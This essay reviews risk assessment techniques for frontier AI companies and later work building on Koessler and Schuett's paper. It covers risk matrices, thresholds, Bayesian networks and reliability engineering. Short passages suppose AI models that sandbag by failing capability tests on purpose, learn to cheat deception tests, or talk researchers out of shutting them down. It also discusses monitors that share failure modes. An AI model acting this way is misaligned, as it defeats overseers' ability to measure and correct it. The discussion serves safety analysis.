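A checklist is a set of standard questions for a recurring decision, such as whether to start a research project or publish a result. It may also contain rules, such as requiring an employee who answers "yes" to a certain question to consult management. No single publication is likely to cause a catastrophe, but the effects of many small decisions can add up, and a central risk team cannot review them all. With checklists, staff across the company can assess these decisions using questions the company controls. This becomes more valuable as the company grows.

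Employees who find a checklist annoying may ignore it or fill it in without thinking. Fixed questions also miss risks that nobody foresaw when writing them. Open-ended questions can help, but answering them requires more expertise, so there is a trade-off between simplicity and usefulness. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping checklists as short as possible.

### Risk matrices

To build a risk matrix, a company makes one scale for consequences and one for likelihood, usually with three to five levels each. The levels can be numbers, such as deaths or annual probabilities, or words, such as "major" and "remote". The likelihood scale must specify a time period, because an event that is unlikely this year may be likely within 20 years. The company then assigns each combination of consequence and likelihood to a priority band. It can attach a rule to each band, such as always treating risks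 in the top band. The rules should reflect the company's risk tolerance.

For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest adding a "global" level above "catastrophic" and giving more weight to consequence than to likelihood. A global risk in the third-highest likelihood level might belong in the top band, while a "major" risk in the highest likelihood level might only be in the second. The likelihoods could come from a Delphi panel's estimates.

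If the likelihood is too uncertain, a company can replace it with vulnerability, meaning how exposed the system is to harm. Vulnerability depends mainly on whether effective controls exist, which a bow tie or STPA can help to establish. The company no longer has to guess a probability, but it loses information. A matrix based on vulnerability could give a plausible threat and a far-fetched one the same rating if the company had no defence against either.

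The result also depends on how finely the company divides its risks. As an illustration, suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100 a year. The company calls anything from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 "occasional" and anything from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 "remote", and its rule is to treat every catastrophic risk that is at least occasional. It must therefore treat this one. Now it lists ten independent routes to the same catastrophe, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. All ten are remote, so the rule does not require it to treat any of them. But the chance that at least one occurs is:

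1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996

This is still almost exactly 1 in 100. Koessler and Schuett recommend a consistent level of detail, which makes comparisons between risks fairer. But a company could still move every risk below its threshold by splitting each one into ten routes, so it also needs to add up the routes that lead to the same outcome. This is especially important if it follows another of their suggestions and rates the sources of catastrophes instead of the catastrophes themselves.

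### Cox's criticism and the replies

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found through mathematical analysis that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly selected pairs of hazards. They can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, matrices can be "worse than useless", because they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

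Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how the reversal happens. Cox measured risk as frequency × severity and considered hazards that all lie on a falling line:

frequency = z − severity

Suppose that z is 0.75 and that a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.45 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it "low". Its risk is 0.135. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it "medium", but its risk is only 0.065. Every "medium" hazard on this line has a smaller risk than every "low" one. The matrix therefore puts any two hazards with different ratings in the wrong order, which is worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

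AI risks probably follow this pattern to some extent, since mild harms are common and no catastrophe has yet happened. A matrix would therefore be least reliable for comparing catastrophic risks with a company's ordinary ones, which is one of the uses Koessler and Schuett propose. They list value judgements, the level of detail and the misuse of rankings as limitations, but not these reversals.

Careful colouring of a risk matrix can prevent the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three conditions. Every risk in a red cell must be greater than every risk in a green one, a gradual rise in risk must not jump from green straight to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as possible. With three colours, only one colouring of a 3×3 matrix meets all three conditions. The lowest-likelihood row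 and lowest-consequence column are green, the cell where both ratings are highest is red, and the other three cells are yellow. An article on risk management in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrix cells inconsistently.

But in the consistent matrix, the whole row for the lowest likelihood is green, even at the highest consequence, so human extinction could end up in a green cell. The row is green because the lowest likelihood level extends down to a probability of zero, where the expected harm is tiny whatever the consequence. The extra weight Koessler and Schuett give to consequence could avoid this, but a company that adds it is making a value judgement and no longer ranks risks by frequency × severity.

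Vatanpour and colleagues offer the most careful defence of matrices, because they tested Cox's concern on data. They placed 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions in a matrix, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. Its resolution was poor, as risks rated "low" differed by a factor of 1,000. Errors appeared only when the researchers added points generated from a curve fitted to the real data. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive decision-making", rather than be abandoned wholesale.

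This answers only part of the criticism. Blood banks had already reduced their worst risks, so the data included no risks in the two highest categories, where mistakes would matter most. The frequencies also came from records of actual infections, and AGI companies have no such records for catastrophes.

In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, objected to multiplying probability by impact at all. Engineers on that programme defined five levels on each axis in specific technical terms for each class of risk, and a board reviewed the evidence before placing a risk in the matrix. This makes the ratings less arbitrary, but it does not help to rank two risks in the same cell. Risk matrices remain popular, and *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework to fix their faults when forecasters use them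 to issue hazard warnings.

Koessler and Schuett's recommendation of risk matrices seems too strong. A matrix is a reasonable way to start a discussion, separate very large risks from very small ones, and show the result to a board, but it is a poor way to choose between two serious risks, which an AGI company would often need to do. If the company has probability estimates, it should keep them alongside the matrix's colours.

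### NVIDIA's scoring system

The chip company NVIDIA has published a related method. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a table that rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest rating counts. An object detector for shops would score 1 for both its use and its capabilities, but if it could act without a user's approval, it would score 5 for autonomy and therefore 5 overall. Frontier models also score 5. A model with this score needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee. (NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models at the time.)

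The detailed assessment then gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Neither part is a risk matrix in Koessler and Schuett's sense, because neither places risks in a grid of consequence against likelihood. The formula lets engineers see which factor a control would change. For example, limiting how often people can use a model slows the onset of harm. But the severity term includes only duration and speed, not the number of people harmed, so a permanent, instantaneous harm to one person would get the same severity score as one to a million people. The worked example, on disinformation, also starts from a score of 49, which the published weights cannot produce because the two highest possible scores are 64 and 48.

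### Using the techniques together

Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks continuously, and above all before training or deploying a model. Most of the ten techniques can be useful at any stage, but their examples suggest how a company might combine them:

- **Before training**, it could use its typologies to choose the categories for a fishbone diagram, ask a Delphi panel which dangerous capabilities might appear, and use a bow tie or STPA to check whether it could contain them.
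- **Before deployment**, it could use cross-impact analysis to estimate how competitors would react, and a risk matrix to decide which risks to treat first.
- **During monitoring**, it could draw a bow tie for users who evade its safeguards, record misuse with a checklist, and watch for signs that one of its bad scenarios is coming true.

Koessler and Schuett recommend using several techniques at once because each leaves something out. For example, a Delphi estimate does not show whether the controls work. The IEC 31010 standard also recommends this for new and complex problems that people have little experience with.

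Agreement between the techniques can be misleading when one uses the results of another. If a typology omits a risk, the fishbone diagram, bow tie and matrix that the company builds from it will probably omit it too. Scenario analysis and the fishbone method work in opposite directions, and a company would learn more from using both if separate groups did them and compared results only afterwards.

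## The limits the authors conceded and how later work has used the paper

Koessler and Schuett call the ten techniques, even used together, "by no means sufficient" for assessing catastrophic risks, and want companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies as well. A fishbone diagram might suggest that a model could talk a researcher out of shutting it down, but only a test can show whether a particular model is persuasive enough. The test doesn't show which controls would stop the model or how much harm it could do.

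Koessler and Schuett concede several other limits. They studied catastrophic risks separately from a company's other risks, although a company short of money may cut its safety work. They expect AI to need its own techniques, as other industries have theirs. Their advice is general, so each company would have to adapt it. They suggest hiring experienced risk analysts because people who don't know how to use a technique may get a false sense of security from it.

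Acting on a risk assessment may also be harder and more expensive than carrying it out. Koessler and Schuett think it essential that companies set up structures and processes to make the results affect decisions, but they say little about what these should be. They also leave risk tolerance undefined. When they explain risk matrices, they assume that the company has already decided how much risk it will accept. They acknowledge that this is circular, because a company needs risk assessments to choose a sensible tolerance but needs a tolerance to evaluate the risks. Without one, a matrix can rank risks but cannot show which, if any, the company should accept.

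### Deciding how much risk is too much

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung took up this question a year later in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that requires extra safety measures once a model has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds by then, but no company seemed to have a clear limit on the risk itself.

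Older industries do have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two thresholds like these and require companies to make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable". The 2023 review left that principle out, but in the 2024 paper it is one of the main ways to take the cost of safety measures into account.

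AI companies can't just copy a risk threshold from another industry, because these thresholds differ so much. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and works out how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded the limit. When deciding whether to release a model, the company relies mostly on the capability threshold, because tests of capabilities are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. Until those estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

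This caution is understandable, but it weakens one of their own arguments. They say that a threshold set in advance can stop a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they also let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates show to be too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company in a hurry could usually find one reason or the other. They also suggest that a company that crosses a threshold should have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. This seems better, because it gives the threshold some force even when the risk estimate is poor.

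The paper also partly addresses the problem of companies splitting a large risk into small ones. The fewer scenarios a threshold covers, the stricter it should be. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, but replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed is about the same, since 3 × 30 is 90, but a launch company gains nothing by dividing a hazard into smaller ones.

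A threshold that counts only harm within 12 months would suit a company's planning, but it would miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

### Who cites the review, and for what

Koessler and colleagues make little use of the earlier review in this paper, citing it in a footnote as a source for causal maps. The same footnote gives "fault trees" and "event trees" as common terms for models of how harm occurs.

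Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, place the review in a "preliminary literature" on applying risk management to AI. Their framework covers more than the review, adding risk treatment and the division of responsibility within a company. It recommends some of the same techniques, including fishbone diagrams for sorting newly discovered risks and Delphi surveys for estimating probabilities, but it cites other sources for both, so the citation doesn't show that anyone adopted them because of the review. Siméon Campos commented on a draft of the review, and his co-author Malcolm Murray also advised Koessler and Schuett, so either group could have influenced the other.

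In January 2025, an international report for policymakers also cited the review as guidance on applying practices from other fields to AI. The report's 2026 edition cites it for the bow tie method, which Koessler and Schuett had taken from the IEC standard, but uses other sources for fishbone diagrams, the Delphi technique, risk matrices and STPA. The 2026 edition also warns that there is still limited evidence that AI risk management practices work in the real world.

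These citations show that researchers find the review a convenient reference, but they are not evidence that AGI companies follow its advice. About a year and a half after the review appeared, Campos and colleagues found that the companies' published safety policies generally did not build on or even mention the risk management literature, and that they departed from its norms without clear justification. Companies may still use the techniques internally without saying so.

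### The return of the excluded techniques

Some of the techniques that Koessler and Schuett excluded have done better in later work than the ones they chose. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to model risks as nuclear engineers do in probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees with event trees. The developer would break each route to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each step.

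The developer then chooses a measurable indicator of the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and another of the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they stop. With the risk tolerance, this makes three values, any two of which determine the third.

One of their examples of a risk tolerance is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model with a certain test score would create a 40% chance without safeguards, and that safeguards reduce the chance in proportion to the share of attacks they stop, c. The company then needs:

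0.4 × (1 − c) ≤ 0.1, so c ≥ 0.75

Suppose the tolerance is a 10% chance of damage, and the risk model estimates a 40% chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop at least three-quarters of attacks. But if the true chance without safeguards is 80%, safeguards that stop three-quarters of attacks leave a 20% chance of damage, twice the tolerance. Checking the test score and the safeguards wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it is in the risk model that connects them.

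*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what they are. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control.

Their main objection to classical probabilistic risk assessment is that it assumes analysts can broadly identify a system's failure modes in advance. This was reasonable for the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, because a reactor has known components and operating limits. It is less reasonable for a language model, which works in open-ended environments, has opaque reasoning, and can fail in ways that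 hide the error.

This complaint differs from Koessler and Schuett's, which was that the trees are too simple for interacting causes. It also applies to several techniques they recommended, since a bow tie needs an event in the middle and a risk matrix needs a list of risks. Campos and colleagues try to address this with open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside any predefined category. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. A company might assume in its risk model that an AI can help with a biological weapon only through what it learned in training, until testers notice that a user could supply the missing knowledge. The company would then have to revise its risk model. This helps, but testers can still miss dangers they never think to look for.

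Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment itself. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, their method works as follows:

1. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect.
2. They consider the dangers of both competence and incompetence. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws could help an attacker, while one that is bad at it could approve unsafe code.
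3. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible.
4. They place each risk in a band instead of giving a single probability, and record their assumptions and uncertainty.

Because the search starts from the system, it depends less on which accidents people have already imagined. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper, and their description cites no test of whether the method finds dangers that others miss. The bands are less misleading than exact figures would be, but assessors still have to judge which band is right.

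### Bayesian networks and what a test can reveal

Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for quantitative risk models. One estimates risk scenario by scenario, and the other uses Bayesian networks to help set thresholds. The advantage of Bayesian networks, which Koessler and Schuett had excluded, is that they can show how one unknown fact affects several steps of an attack.

To take an invented example, a cyberattack has two stages, and the attacker relies on an AI model for both. There is a 50% chance that the model is highly capable. If it is, each stage has an 80% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The attack's chance of success is then:

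0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.325

As with the monitor and the human reviewer, treating the two stages as independent would give the wrong answer, about 0.20.

The network can also take account of new evidence. Suppose that a highly capable model passes a certain test 90% of the time and a weaker one passes it 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is highly capable rises from 50% to:

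(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The attack's chance of success then rises to about 53%. If the model fails the test, the chance falls to about 8%.

These calculations are easy for two stages and one test. They become harder as the network grows, and a realistic network needs far more probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that it is difficult to get well-calibrated probabilities from experts. A company that replaced cross-impact analysis with a Bayesian network would therefore still depend on much the same expert judgements.

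The most worrying number in the example is the low risk estimate after a model fails the test, because it assumes that a highly capable model fails only 10% of the time. A highly capable model that could recognise the test and had a reason to hide its abilities might fail much more often, and the network would then underestimate its risk.

### A reliability engineer's criticism

The same worry appears in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI that is smarter than humans. The essay represents only the views of its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil.

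Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones. A flat tyre is evident, but a flat spare may go unnoticed until the driver needs it. The engineer fears that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Training a model to pass tests for deception may also teach it to cheat on the tests and deceive people more skilfully. A bow tie diagram would still show the test as a control, even though the test no longer worked.

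The engineer thinks that traditional methods of risk assessment "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI, because nobody has the historical data or detailed causal models they need. The essay still uses a risk matrix for a rough comparison. At a well-run refinery, companies routinely accept at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and even 5% is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit.

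The comparison is loose, as the engineer admits, because the survey figure covers a whole field and has no fixed period. If the 5% is spread evenly over 50 years, a purely illustrative assumption, the annual chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is still more than 300 times Compton's limit.

This challenges the view that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide anything. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 is useless for choosing between a 1% risk and a 2% risk, but it can still be good enough to show that a risk is far above any limit an older industry would accept. However, the 5% comes from opinions about an unprecedented event, so anyone who thinks those opinions are worthless has no reason to accept the conclusion. The 5% also doesn't measure how much risk one company would add by releasing one model, which is what that company has to decide.

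The engineer's request for more openness does not depend on the survey. Mature industries commonly tell decision-makers how large a risk is if nothing is done, what they propose to do about it, and how much risk would remain. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the remaining risk. Without such an estimate, outsiders cannot tell what risk tolerance, if any, a company is applying.

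### When the other exclusions might lapse

Koessler and Schuett would reconsider the other exclusions under conditions such as employees overseeing a dangerous AI system or one AI system keeping another in check. They do not claim either condition has been met, but one can infer from the later proposals that both become more likely as companies adopt stronger safeguards.

The framework by Campos and colleagues, for example, relies on containment and controls on deployed models. Someone has to set these up correctly each time and respond when they fail. If a model is dangerous enough to need containment, a mistake in this routine work could have serious consequences, so human reliability analysis would become relevant.

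The lack of data would also be less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. A company cannot collect statistics on AI catastrophes, but it can measure how often its reviewers miss forbidden behaviour. Suppose it secretly inserts 1,000 examples of such behaviour into the material they review, and they miss 20. The error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. The true rate for real cases might be higher, because colleagues may write examples that are easier to spot than behaviour a model has tried to hide.

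When one AI system monitors another, failure modes and effects analysis could help a company work out what happens if the monitor crashes, falls behind or covers only part of the model's activity. But this method examines failures one at a time, and two AI systems built from the same base model may miss the same problems. The company would also need something like the nuclear industry's analysis of common-cause failures, or it could mistakenly count the two systems as independent safeguards.
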